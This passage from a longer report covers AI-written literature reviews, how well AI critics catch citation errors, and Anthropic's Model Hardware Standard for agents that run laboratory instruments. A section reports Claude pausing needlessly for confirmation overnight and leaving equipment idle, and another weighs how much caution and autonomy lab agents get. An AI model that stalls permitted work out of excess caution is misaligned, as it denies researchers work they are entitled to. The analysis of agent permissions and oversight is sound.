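Lecoq told The Scientist that the reviews are produced much faster than human-written ones, cover far more papers and have better provenance, and that he will keep using Claude Science. But Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that the application also made occasional mistakes, so Lecoq's team had to check the reviews carefully.

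He also said that it could not read papers behind paywalls. This can matter a great deal. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, McGuire (2026) tested six AI tools against a published review of a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. That review drew on 102 articles. Claude Code found 15 of them by itself and 79 with access to a university library. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, went from 42 to 82. Lecoq's system may do better than 15 out of 102 without a library, since he designed it for literature reviews, but a review can cover thousands of papers and still lack an important part of the literature. The gap may also be hard to see, because abstracts are usually free and an agent could take a claim and a number from the abstract of a paper it cannot open. The database entry would look complete even though the agent had never seen the methods.

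Lecoq's most serious criticism concerns the quality of studies. A good reviewer does not simply count the papers for and against an idea, because one careful experiment can outweigh five poor ones. Lecoq could get Claude to weigh papers in this way to some extent, but he said it needed more work, and that scientists learn to question data in a way AI models have not yet fully grasped. "It's about doubting the next token," he told Mackenzie. (A token is a word or piece of a word, and language models write by predicting one after another.)

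McGuire found something similar when she gave three of the tools all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume substantially. They picked out all 18 that did, but also included 40% to 79% of the 84 that only mentioned it in passing. Two experts then read the tools' written reviews, without knowing which tool had produced them, and found them largely accurate but short on insight, with some unsupported claims and some overstatement of how far scientists agree. One would expect a tool that gives every paper the same weight to overstate agreement.

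AI models may be better judges of research than this suggests, however. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors compared AI-written and human-written reports on unpublished papers and preferred the AI's in a large majority of cases. Writing a report on one paper is different from weighing thousands against each other, but it does require finding that paper's flaws. Part of Lecoq's problem may therefore be what his system stores. An agent that read the whole paper might well notice that the experimenters used only four mice, but if it stores just a claim and a number, the agent that writes the section won't have that information. Adding the sample size and the main weakness to each entry might help more than a better model would.

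Lecoq also finds people better at connecting distant ideas, especially when the connection is not already in the model's training data. The design may contribute, since a separate agent writes each section. An agent writing about vision and another writing about hearing could each describe half of the same pattern, and the review would miss the connection unless the planning agent noticed it.

### Why a critic can miss the writer's mistakes

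The number of wrong citations left in a review depends heavily on the critic. As a hypothetical example, suppose a review of more than 100 pages has 500 citations and the writer gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 10 errors. A critic that catches 80% of these leaves two. That would be a respectable result, and many human authors do worse.

Adding a second critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If it caught 80% of the two that remain, fewer than one error would be left per review. But if both critics have trouble with the same kind of sentence, the second will miss the same two errors, and so would a third.

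Lecoq's critics presumably run on Claude, as his writers do, because Claude Science runs on Claude. Suppose a paper reports that responses rose 30% above baseline, meaning the activity before any image appeared, and the writer takes "baseline" to mean the response to an expected image. The original sentence is easy to misread, and a critic built on the same model was trained on the same text, so it is likely to make the same mistake and approve the citation.

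*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao et al., 2026) measured this effect with questions about medical images. Six AI models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had given which answer. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was its own, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5. Even when the answer was hidden and the model had to solve the problem again, it gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time.

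These were small models looking at images, and they accepted 71% of wrong answers overall. Claude would surely do much better at comparing a sentence with a source, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to get the same things wrong, and that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Replacing one Claude model with another as the critic may therefore help less than hoped.

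Using a model from another company seems more promising. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at checking whether other agents' work met a list of requirements. On research tasks, the three models' checking mistakes overlapped by only 16% on average, although their overall scores were similar.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the idea directly on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 57%. But two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Because the errors were planted, the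 experiment also cannot show whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it makes naturally. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, which suggests that 80% is an optimistic figure for a critic, at least for material like this.

Some checks do not need a language model. An ordinary program can look up a reference and confirm that the article exists and has the right title, so it catches invented references even when they look plausible. The Gallant Lab, a neuroscience group that has published its own agent toolkit for writing reviews, uses scripts to verify the papers an agent finds before anyone relies on them. Its agents process about 70 papers in five to ten minutes. With these checks automated, the critics can concentrate on whether each paper supports the sentence that cites it, which an ordinary program cannot judge.

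Nejat and colleagues had ten models read 31 studies of predictive processing and score how far each supported three hypotheses, using a glossary of 36 concepts written by human experts. The models agreed with each other far more than they would by chance. They may still share a misreading, but their disagreements show an expert which papers to reread. Lecoq's team could similarly have a second company's model extract the claim and number from each paper, then send only the mismatches to a person.

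Omissions would remain difficult to catch, because a missing caveat leaves no text for a critic to compare with the source. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that missing steps in an argument were the hardest kind of error for AI models to detect, harder than contradictions or inventions. One model caught 31% of the omissions when asked generally to find errors, and 79% when given a list of the kinds of error to look for, with no more false alarms. Instructions aimed specifically at omissions raised this to 90%, but the model then also reported errors in half of the error-free arguments. Lecoq's team can probably make large gains by rewriting the critics' instructions, as it is now doing with experts. But even with good instructions, a critic that checks a review's 500 citations will not detect that the review should have cited another paper unless it also searches the literature.

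## Connecting agents to microscopes at Janelia

Lecoq's agents need only papers and data files, but an agent that runs experiments has to control instruments, which manufacturers rarely design to work together. Virginie Ruetten, who studies how sleep helps the body recover from stress, had this problem in Misha Ahrens's laboratory at Janelia. Anthropic reports that her microscope rig used seven programs from different vendors, with no shared interface. She had to start them in a fixed order, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*. The light detectors ran in MATLAB, a programming environment, and the cameras ran in other software.

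The rig is built around a two-photon microscope, which scans a pulsed infrared laser through living tissue and makes one tiny spot glow at a time. Software assembles the spots into an image. This lets biologists film neurons inside a living animal. Experiments may also use video systems and equipment for delivering stimuli and rewards, according to MBF Bioscience, which makes the widely used microscope program ScanImage. ScanImage controls lasers, stages and focusing devices from many vendors, but scientists often write their own code to connect it to everything else, and that code may suit only one laboratory or one experiment.

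The Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification that Anthropic began developing with Janelia, is meant to replace much of this custom code. It lets AI agents find, read and control physical instruments. Anthropic opened an early version to selected laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026.

### Seven programs, up to 21 links

If a camera has to take a picture each time the microscope's stage moves, someone has to write code that reads the stage's position from one program and triggers the camera through another. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) explains that this is hard because the researcher has to learn a different set of commands for each machine, and one machine may accept only Python while another uses Java.

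If each of seven programs had to exchange data with all the others, the rig would need 7 × 6 ÷ 2 = 21 links, and an eighth program would add seven more. With a common interface, each program needs only one driver (software that translates between a computer and a device), so seven programs need seven drivers and an eighth adds one. MCP saves work with databases in much the same way.

In general, n programs need up to n(n − 1)/2 links but only n drivers. The two numbers are equal at three programs, so a common interface does little for a very simple rig. Twenty programs need up to 190 links but only 20 drivers. Few real rigs need every possible link, since the water heater, for example, doesn't need to exchange data with the laser. But drivers are also easier to reuse. A second laboratory with the same camera can use the first laboratory's driver, while a link between a particular camera and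 stage is much less likely to be useful to anyone else.

*Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, as saying that connecting the devices for a complicated experiment takes weeks.

### Bast's shared list

MHS grew out of an idea of Bast's, according to noze. Bast works in the laboratory of Nelson Spruston, the campus director. His idea was to keep the current state of the whole rig in one list of named values, called a state dictionary. One entry might give the height of the stage and another the power of the laser. The list sits in shared memory, which is memory that several programs can use directly, so any program that attaches to it can read every entry.

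This removes the need for links between pairs of devices. When the stage moves, its program updates the height in the list. The camera's program monitors that entry and takes a picture when it changes. Neither program contains code about the other. Shared memory is also very fast, because the programs don't have to send each other messages. Bast told Buntz that devices using MHS communicate "at bare-metal speed".

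A shared list creates a new problem if two programs change the same entry. For example, an agent could move the stage while the microscope is taking an image. Programmers have well-known ways to prevent this, such as letting only one program change each entry, but Anthropic has not published how MHS handles it.

It is unclear whether the standard is part of the February agreement with HHMI. It would fit there very well, but Anthropic's August announcement does not mention the agreement or give a start date for the collaboration on MHS. Alek Kemeny, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said in a promotional video in August that the company had been putting AI to work in laboratories and factories "for the past year", which would mean since about August 2025, six months before the agreement. He was speaking generally, though, so the remark does not date the work with Janelia. Bast's list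 may be older than both the agreement and this work.

### How an agent learns to use an instrument

A biologist might want an agent to film the brain of a young zebrafish while slowly warming its water. Zebrafish are a natural choice. *WHOLISTIC ExM* (Ruetten, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for preparing them for whole-body expansion microscopy, in which researchers physically enlarge preserved tissue to see finer detail.

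The biologist first needs an MHS driver for each device. Whatever commands a device normally uses, its driver offers the same few basic ones, which Anthropic calls primitives. "Read" gets a value, such as the water temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also makes the device discoverable by presenting it in a standard format that agents and other devices can find over a network. The agent can then look up which instruments the rig has without being given a list.

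Using an instrument safely takes more than knowing its commands. Anthropic gives the example of a robot arm, whose weight affects how one should move it but may not appear in its code. Facts like this are usually in a paper manual or the operator's memory. Users can write them in ordinary language in the driver's tags, or chat with an agent that interviews them about their setup.

From the tags, the driver automatically produces a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Anthropic has not published the format, but the file for the zebrafish experiment might contain something like this:

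| Item | Commands | Enforced limit | Note from the biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water temperature | read, write | 26–30 °C | Takes ten minutes to settle after a change |
| Stage height | read, write | 0–4 mm | Above 4 mm the dish hits the lens |
| Laser power | read, write | 0–30 mW | Start low, because bright light bothers the fish |
| Tail camera | read | none | The picture is upside down |

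The agent can then operate the instruments by calling them as tools through MCP, typing commands on the command line, or writing code. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) describes MHS as "built on" MCP, but Anthropic lists MCP as only one of these three routes. Models from other companies can also use MHS.

### Limits and notes

The driver should enforce the limits in the table's third column, so it should block a command to raise the stage to 6 mm even if the agent has misread everything else in the file. The notes in the fourth column only help if the agent reads and acts on them. An agent that forgets that the water takes ten minutes to settle will record ten minutes of misleading data without breaking any limit.

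It is therefore important to turn a note into a limit wherever possible. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes how a manufacturer could limit the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm. The article adds that the EU's Machinery Regulation will begin to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027. A fixed limit in ordinary code is presumably not an AI-based safety function, so manufacturers may have another reason to prefer it.

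Fixed limits can also fail. If a biologist types 40 instead of 4.0 for the stage height limit, it will never protect the lens. And a limit on each command may not protect the sample from many permitted commands in a row. SiliconANGLE suggests that a laboratory could cap laser strength because too much light can damage a sample. But the damage often depends on total exposure, so an agent that kept the laser at a permitted 30 mW for an hour could still bleach or kill the cells. It is not public whether an MHS driver can limit total exposure.

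MBF Bioscience has described its own precautions in more detail than Anthropic has. It is building an MHS driver for ScanImage, which Anthropic says runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. The driver checks the entire configuration before the microscope can start recording. During a recording, an agent can change only a deliberately short list of settings. An emergency stop reaches the hardware without waiting behind other commands. If it had to wait for 100 commands that each took a tenth of a second, it would take effect ten seconds late.

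MBF Bioscience also writes that agents stay within a device's declared limits "by default", which leaves open whether someone can switch the limits off. As of its announcement, the company was still testing the driver and had not made it available to customers.

### Why the agent writes a script

An agent that reasons about each step takes seconds to decide, and often longer. A two-photon microscope can typically record about 30 images a second, so it would record 150 images while an agent thought for five seconds. A startled young zebrafish begins to swim away within a few hundredths of a second. If the biologist wanted to flash a light whenever the fish moved its tail, an agent would be far too slow.

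With MHS, the agent can instead combine driver commands in a code file that runs without it. The script for this experiment would repeatedly read the tail camera and turn on the light when it detected movement. The agent does its reasoning beforehand, when it writes the script, and can look in every few minutes to see how the experiment is going. (The laser scanner needs much finer timing than a script can reliably provide, and dedicated electronics handle that.)

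Anthropic watched Claude arrive at this approach while aligning a laser. Claude made an adjustment, checked through a camera how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it had worked out how the controls affected the beam. It then wrote what it had learned into a deterministic script, which follows the same rules every time, so that a single command could align the laser without further reasoning by Claude.

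Scripts are also cheaper, as SiliconANGLE notes, because nobody has to pay to run a model at each step. Their most useful feature for science may be that people can read them. Anthropic promised traceable reasoning in February, and a saved script is one of the clearest forms it could take. A colleague can check the script before it runs on the microscope and run it again a year later. Noze found the same pattern across the early projects, including one in which the quantum computing company QuEra had Claude write a script to stabilise a laser, and considers it the most solid part of the approach.

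A script, however, can deal only with what its author anticipated. If the fish drifts out of view, a simple script will keep filming empty water. An agent that checks the images from time to time could notice this and stop the recording. So the agent is still useful during the experiment, but mainly for decisions that can be made slowly.

### What Bast and Ruetten report

Bast used MHS to control a microscope examining neurons. He had it move across the sample, change depth and capture side views in real time, according to Buntz. Bast said he could try things much faster and spend more of his attention on scientific questions. Once the devices are connected, he said, "running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it."

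Ruetten used the standard to connect her seven programs through one shared state dictionary. Adding a camera used to take her several days and now takes minutes, according to noze, and the work no longer grows with the number of devices already on the rig. The news site gmagazine reports that she now starts all seven programs with one click on a dashboard instead of launching each separately.

These reported gains are more concrete than the Allen Institute's promise of "months to hours" because they concern a named rig and a task that someone has done. They are consistent with Anthropic's general claim that MHS cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. However, the gains are in setting up and running the equipment and do not yet include any findings about sleep or neurons.

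It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the standard. Bast said that the agent speeds up the setup, and Anthropic acknowledges that many developers already use Claude Code to work with individual pieces of equipment. Some of the days Ruetten saves may therefore come from an AI model writing the code, which would have helped her even without MHS. To separate the two effects, someone could time an agent connecting the same devices twice, once in pairs and once through MHS. The times would probably be similar with two or three devices, but MHS should be much faster with seven.

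How much a laboratory gains will depend on how often it changes its equipment. Janelia's scientists invent microscopes and rebuild them constantly, so they benefit from being able to add a camera in minutes. A hospital laboratory that runs the same test on the same machine for ten years would save a few weeks only once, when it installs the machine.

### Older standards for laboratory equipment

Anthropic was not quite right when it wrote in its announcement that there had been "no standardized way" to integrate devices. SiLA 2, a standard for connecting laboratory instruments, has existed since 2018, and programmers still maintain it. OPC UA does a similar job for industrial machines and has an extension for laboratory equipment. In August 2026, Noze found recent work on free software for both standards, and versions of SiLA 2 in Python, C#, C++, Rust and Java.

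Both standards already do much of what MHS does. Under SiLA 2, each instrument comes with a structured file that lists its commands and the values it can report. Other software can find the instrument on a network, read the file and send commands to the instrument. The file can also include a written description of each command and upper and lower limits on a value. OPC UA similarly lets software browse a machine's data, with units and expected ranges. A programmer could connect an agent to an instrument through either standard without waiting for MHS.

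According to Noze, the main difference is the device description, which in MHS is meant for an AI model to read and includes physical constraints and safety limits. SiLA 2 and OPC UA mainly help programs exchange data, and they can omit a lot of detail because the programmer who connects the instruments has the manual and can ask a colleague. A SiLA 2 file might specify that a command moves the stage to a given height in millimetres. An MHS tag could add that this particular stage sticks in cold weather, or that moving it quickly makes waves that shake the fish.

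This is a modest technical addition, since someone could put the same sentences into a SiLA 2 description, but it may matter more in practice. A manufacturer usually writes an instrument's SiLA 2 file before selling it and cannot know about the waves in Ruetten's dish. With MHS, the people who use the instrument every day can add what they know, and an agent will interview them if they don't write it down. This could help whoever takes over a microscope after a colleague leaves.

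Speed may be another difference. SiLA 2 sends messages over a network, which works well for a robot that moves a plate every minute. Bast's shared memory suits a microscope better, because several programs have to react to each other many times a second.

A laboratory could use both standards. A programmer could write an MHS driver that passes commands to a SiLA 2 instrument, so the laboratory could keep its existing connections and add the description for the agent. The laboratory could test whether the description prevents mistakes by giving an agent the same instrument twice, once with its SiLA 2 file and once with an MHS reference file, and counting the errors. Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

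### What MHS cannot do yet

MHS does not work with hardware that lacks a programmable interface, such as a microscope that people focus by turning a knob. Anthropic is working with manufacturers of such devices to build in drivers. However, according to noze, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University managed to include a plate reader that people could operate only through windows on a screen.

Anthropic also warns that experts still have to oversee Claude, because it learns about the physical world through text and images and its spatial and physical reasoning is limited. Reading a robot arm's weight in a reference file does not give Claude a feel for how a heavy arm swings.

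The larger problem is that outsiders cannot read the standard. Anthropic had not published the specification when it opened the preview, and laboratories have to apply for access. It plans to make MHS open source after working with the first users on safety tests, and to publish what it learns from them. As of early December 2026 it did not appear to have done so, and in late November its announcement still described the release as a future step. Programmers have put projects inspired by MHS on the code-sharing site GitHub, but they are guessing at the details, and one project's description calls it a stopgap until the real specification arrives.

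Noze also lists a licence, a written security model and a conformance suite (a set of tests for whether a driver follows the standard) as missing in August. The security model may be the most urgent of these, because MHS makes instruments easy to find and control over a network, and an intruder could take advantage of that. A laboratory needs to know who can send a command to its laser, how the driver checks their identity, and who can change the safety limits.

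## Tests of agent-run instruments in other laboratories

Anthropic also shared early versions of MHS with a few groups outside Janelia. Five described how they used it: the drug company Genentech, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington, the laboratory-automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, and the quantum-computer company QuEra. Their accounts warrant some caution because they chose the tasks and reported the results themselves, and Anthropic might not have mentioned laboratories that tried MHS and gave up. But several partners were candid about what went wrong, and one measured its results very thoroughly.

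### QuEra's laser

QuEra's trial is by far the best measured of the five, though it does not involve biology. The company's computers use lasers to control individual atoms. The laser in the trial must hold its frequency to about one part in a trillion, according to noze. Changes in temperature, vibration and pressure constantly shift the frequency, and feedback circuits correct it. When a disturbance is too large for the circuits to correct, the laser loses its "lock" and the computer stops.

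Turning the knob back does not always restore the lock, because the laser tends to run at certain frequencies, called modes. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) compares them to dips in which a ball can settle. A hard knock sends the ball into a neighbouring dip, where it stays, so the laser looks locked but is at the wrong frequency. To recover it, someone has to move a coarse control far enough to return the laser to its original mode, ease off at the right moment, and check the wavelength against an absolute reference. This takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes, plus the drive to the laboratory if it happens at night.

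Four QuEra specialists had already written a script for this job. According to noze, the script copied a person's steps, took about 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time. QuEra says it took two to three weeks to write, while Anthropic says several months. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, notes the discrepancy.

QuEra then gave Claude the same problem on a testbed with about $700,000 of equipment. Noze describes a cycle of four roles, each filled by a fresh instance of Claude. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight. The old script ran the same sequence whatever the problem was, while Claude's version reads the instruments first and adjusts only one or two controls if the frequency has barely moved.

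QuEra tested the finished script, with no AI model running, on seven kinds of disturbance, such as a blocked beam or electrical noise. It ran 100 trials of each and gave the script no information about what had gone wrong. The script recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%). Most recoveries took less than six seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14 seconds. QuEra traced the five failures to one problem with the rig, and the script correctly reported each one. Accurate failure reports are almost as important as the success rate, because a false report of success would leave the computer running at the wrong frequency.

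Out of 100 lost locks, the old script would have left 42 for a person to fix, which would take an expert between three and a half and seven hours. The new script would leave fewer than one. QuEra may not have measured the old script's 58% success rate on the same seven disturbances, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but it is surely large.

Claude also tuned the lock by adjusting 12 settings that affect one another. Noze reports that Claude reduced the error from 15.7 millivolts with a specialist's settings to 1.55 millivolts in 16 unattended hours. Because Claude was trying to improve this same measure, the gain needed an independent check. The specialist retuned the laser from scratch without seeing Claude's settings, and QuEra compared the two results on an instrument that Claude could not influence.

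Claude's and the specialist's results were indistinguishable across the measured band, except that the specialist had left a source of noise near 220 kHz that does not show up on the instruments people normally watch. Correcting that flaw was therefore Claude's only measured gain over a fresh effort by an expert, rather than a tenfold improvement. That is still an excellent result. The laser had been losing its lock 1.6 times an hour, but with Claude's settings it ran for about 19 hours without losing it. At the earlier rate, it would have lost its lock about 30 times.

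### Carnegie Mellon's six faults

The Carnegie Mellon team wanted to automate a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes as a substance is diluted. This required a liquid handler (a pipetting robot), a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The arm, for example, was controlled through job files that someone placed in a folder. Noze reports that the team wrote the drivers and coordination software in about eight hours, whereas a vendor usually needs several weeks.

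The team also tested whether the system would detect six deliberate faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

Even a perfect score on six tests is compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with any failure rate up to about 39%. A system that failed to block 39% of faults would still have a 0.61⁶, or roughly 5%, chance of blocking six in a row. For *n* tests without a failure, the highest compatible rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

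The same reasoning works when some trials fail. If QuEra's script really failed 1.5% of the time, 700 trials would produce about ten failures on average, and five or fewer only about 5% of the time.

| Test | Successes | Highest compatible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| QuEra, disturbances the team caused | 695 of 700 | 1.5% |
| QuEra, disturbances that happened by themselves | 43 of 43 | 6.7% |
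| Carnegie Mellon, faults the team caused | 6 of 6 | 39% |

Carnegie Mellon would need to test 59 faults without a failure to bring the limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

These limits hold only if the tests are a random sample of what can go wrong, and neither team's tests were. Carnegie Mellon's researchers presumably tested faults that they had already thought to guard against. All six faults were present before the equipment moved, so the test doesn't show what happens if the arm drops a plate halfway through. The failure rate could be higher than 39% for faults that nobody anticipated, and close to zero for a missing plate, which the system probably detects the same way each time.

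QuEra's result of 695 out of 700 is likewise a precise estimate only for the seven kinds of disturbance it tested. According to Noze, Claude had developed the script against the same set. Each kind counts equally in the total, though some are surely more common in practice than others. The five misses had one cause, so they could have fallen mostly on one kind of disturbance. If all five did, the script's success rate on that kind would be 95%.

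The second row has a smaller sample, but nobody caused its disturbances deliberately. QuEra kept its testbed in a working laboratory where people walked past, and the laser jumped to another mode 43 times over several weeks. It recovered automatically every time.

### Who may change the experiment

Carnegie Mellon's first dose-response run used a coloured dye in place of a drug, with a top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre. The strongest solutions saturated, and the curve fitted the data poorly, with an R² below 0.9 (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit). The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and ran the experiment again. This time the curve fitted well and the agent accepted it, with no human input at any point. Anthropic reports that the team's experiments were about three times faster than before.

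Most experts would probably have made the same decision, but with a real drug it could be a mistake. The response may level off at high doses because the drug has reached its maximum effect, which is one of the main things a dose-response experiment measures. An agent that kept lowering the dose until the curve looked better could cut off that plateau.

Repeating a run until the curve fits well also makes a good fit by chance more likely. Suppose a faulty assay produces a good-looking curve one time in five. An agent that may try up to five times will get at least one such curve about 67% of the time. The laboratory should therefore keep the data from every discarded plate and the agent's reason for discarding it.

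*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* separates three permissions that the Carnegie Mellon agent had together: to judge whether a measurement is good enough, to use up a fresh plate, and to change the concentration. The distinction is helpful because a laboratory could easily grant the first two and keep the third for a person.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave an agent less freedom. Song was running qPCR, which copies a DNA sequence through cycles of heating and cooling and measures the amount of DNA as it grows. Extra cycles may distort the mixture of sequences in a sample, so someone has to watch the curve of these measurements and choose when to stop. Anthropic's summary describes an agent that watches the curve and stops the procedure at the right time. According to the essay, the agent recognises the pattern and then asks the researcher whether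 to stop. If the answer is yes, it ends the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C.

Song also connected a robotic arm to a liquid handler so that they could pass plates to each other without colliding. In all, Song took less than a week to write the drivers and connect six instruments. Earlier attempts at automation had taken weeks and failed.

Song wants this mainly for economic reasons. Designing a protein on a computer can cost about one cent, while testing it costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour. At those prices, 1,000 designs cost $10 and testing them all costs $100,000, so cheaper designs would save almost nothing. Plate handoffs would suit a test like QuEra's because a dropped plate is easy to recognise and a laboratory can repeat the movement hundreds of times with empty plates.

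### Bubbles

Genentech tried MHS on the BCA assay, a standard test for how much protein a sample contains. A chemical mixture changes colour according to the amount of protein, and a plate reader measures the colour. The result depends on accurate pipetting, which is harder with a thick liquid than with water.

The researchers asked Claude to find the best pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a protein from cow's blood. They scored each attempt by how closely it matched an expert's transfer on the same plate, so the trial could show that Claude came close to an expert but not that it did better. As noze reports, Claude settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both speeds reasonable. The remaining error was about 11 times larger for the protein solution than for water.

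Claude handled some problems without help, such as a failure to pick up a pipette tip, but it mistook an error caused by bubbles for a software problem. It tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Bubbles change the volume that the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface, and spoil the colour reading.

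Each attempt to mix a protein solution changes the solution for the next attempt, so retrying with new settings is less sensible than in programming, where a failed attempt usually changes nothing. The researchers told Claude that the bubbles were causing the error and that it should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson in reusable skills for later agents.

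Tetsuwan Scientific also had trouble with bubbles while using qPCR to study pollution in a Californian creek. A camera in its system detected the bubbles in a reagent tube, and the agent correctly proposed spinning them out in a centrifuge. A camera may therefore do more than a better model to prevent Genentech's mistake, since a picture of bubbles is much harder to misread as a software fault than an error code is.

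The recovery was only partly automatic. In Anthropic's account, as the essay describes it, the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan adds that the system used Slack messages to ask a person to carry the plate to the centrifuge and later to bring it back.

In its other experiment, Tetsuwan measured 9,143 individual transfers to predict how precisely its equipment pipettes. About a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates, not from pipetting. Every machine had worked properly, and no camera would have caught the problem. The team had to change the experiment in several ways, such as randomising the order of the transfers, before it measured pipetting precision.

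The corrected model predicted precision about 12% better than the manufacturer's specification. Tetsuwan says the model did better in 33 of 45 comparisons, while Anthropic says 31. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 33 wins would occur about 0.25% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 31 about 1.6% of the time. The improvement is probably real with either figure. However, Anthropic also gave a probability of about 0.1%, which does not match 31 wins.

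### What the safety limits protect

Noze argues that software isolation, the usual way to contain an agent that makes mistakes, cannot contain a moving robot arm. An agent confined to its own virtual computer can still drive a microscope's lens into a dish if it has permission to move the stage, so the protection has to be in the driver or the machine itself.

QuEra writes in *Holding the Light* that MHS enforces limits and emergency stops at the hardware interface, whatever the model does. QuEra's press release (2026) makes a slightly weaker claim, that agents operate within the limits "by default". MBF Bioscience used the same phrase about its microscope driver.

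Such limits would not have helped at Genentech, where the agent was damaging the sample and the machine was not in danger. Every retry presumably used a speed that the liquid handler allowed. The driver could have prevented the damage with a rule to protect the experiment, such as blocking a well after a bubble error until a person clears it. But someone has to know about bubbles to write that rule, and nobody will think of every such problem in advance.

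Even a command that only reads a value can do harm. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that some measurements use up material or expose a specimen. Taking another microscope image, for example, shines a laser on the sample, whereas reading a thermometer has no effect on it. A laboratory would do better to sort commands by their physical effects than to let an agent "read" freely and require approval only when it "writes", since the agent could then bleach a sample without approval.

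### Scripts that outlast the agent

Across the trials, noze found a pattern in which Claude explores the equipment and leaves a script behind. This fits QuEra's recovery script very well and Genentech's skills fairly well. However, the agent itself judged the curve at Carnegie Mellon and watched the reaction as it happened at the University of Washington. QuEra's tuning also still needs the agent, although the company plans to turn the tuning into a separate tool.

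QuEra's script follows the same rules each time, so the 700 trials tested the same program that will run next month. An agent, by contrast, may act differently in the same situation, and a model update may change its behavior. Carnegie Mellon's agent responded well to one bad curve, but that is little evidence of how it would handle another.

Claude still needed guidance while it wrote the script. QuEra's engineers reviewed each step, and the engineer responsible for the laser more than once stopped Claude from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas. According to noze, Claude could not diagnose hardware faults because it understood the rig only through the rig's software.

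Biologists may find Claude's exploration harder to copy than its script. While tuning the laser, Claude evaluated about 12,500 combinations of settings. Whenever one made the laser lose its lock, the system restored the previous settings, so a mistake wasted a few seconds and no materials. At Song's price of $100 a test, 12,500 evaluations would cost $1.25 million, and some samples cannot be replaced. Laboratories can let an agent explore with water, dye and spare plates, as Genentech and Carnegie Mellon partly did, but running the resulting script on real samples may then reveal problems that didn't occur with water.

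### Caution and idle equipment

Claude often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. Nobody was there to answer during QuEra's overnight runs, so some experiments stayed paused until morning. According to noze, QuEra's team told Anthropic that "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough".

Automated laboratories had this problem before MHS. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials through the night. The work stops when a rack jams or an ingredient runs out. The robots can't always reset themselves, so a graduate student gets an email and a Slack message while asleep.

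How cautious an agent should be depends on what it could ruin. Suppose pausing at midnight would leave the equipment idle for nine hours, and the sample took three weeks, or about 120 working hours, to prepare. If losing an hour of equipment time is as bad as losing an hour of work, the agent should wait whenever the chance of ruining the sample is above 9/120, or 7.5%. If it is handling a plate of dye that someone could replace in half an hour, it should almost never wait.

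Asking a person to approve every step also works poorly, because someone who gets 200 requests a day will soon approve them without reading. The essay recommends that a laboratory approve a procedure and a budget of materials in advance, and have the agent ask only about significant departures. For instance, Carnegie Mellon could allow two extra plates and any top concentration between 50 and 200 micrograms per millilitre. The agent could then have rerun its failed experiment at night without asking, but it would have had to stop if the third plate also failed. The laboratory still has to decide beforehand which departures are significant, which is difficult.

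### Repeating the trials elsewhere

A language model has also run laboratory equipment outside Anthropic's partnerships. Boiko and colleagues described Coscientist, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to design, plan and carry out chemistry experiments, in *Nature* in December 2023. Coscientist came out well before MHS, so it is not evidence that MHS makes equipment faster to connect or safer to operate. The essay's author looked for an independent security evaluation of MHS and found none.

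Outsiders would have trouble repeating most of the five trials as long as they must apply for access to MHS, and QuEra's trial also needs an expensive laser system. Carnegie Mellon's trial is the most promising one to repeat because it used commercial instruments and a harmless dye, and noze reports that the team will publish its drivers. A second laboratory could then run the same experiment and have someone who has never seen the drivers choose the faults.

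## Janelia's AI programme and its 2026 reorganisation

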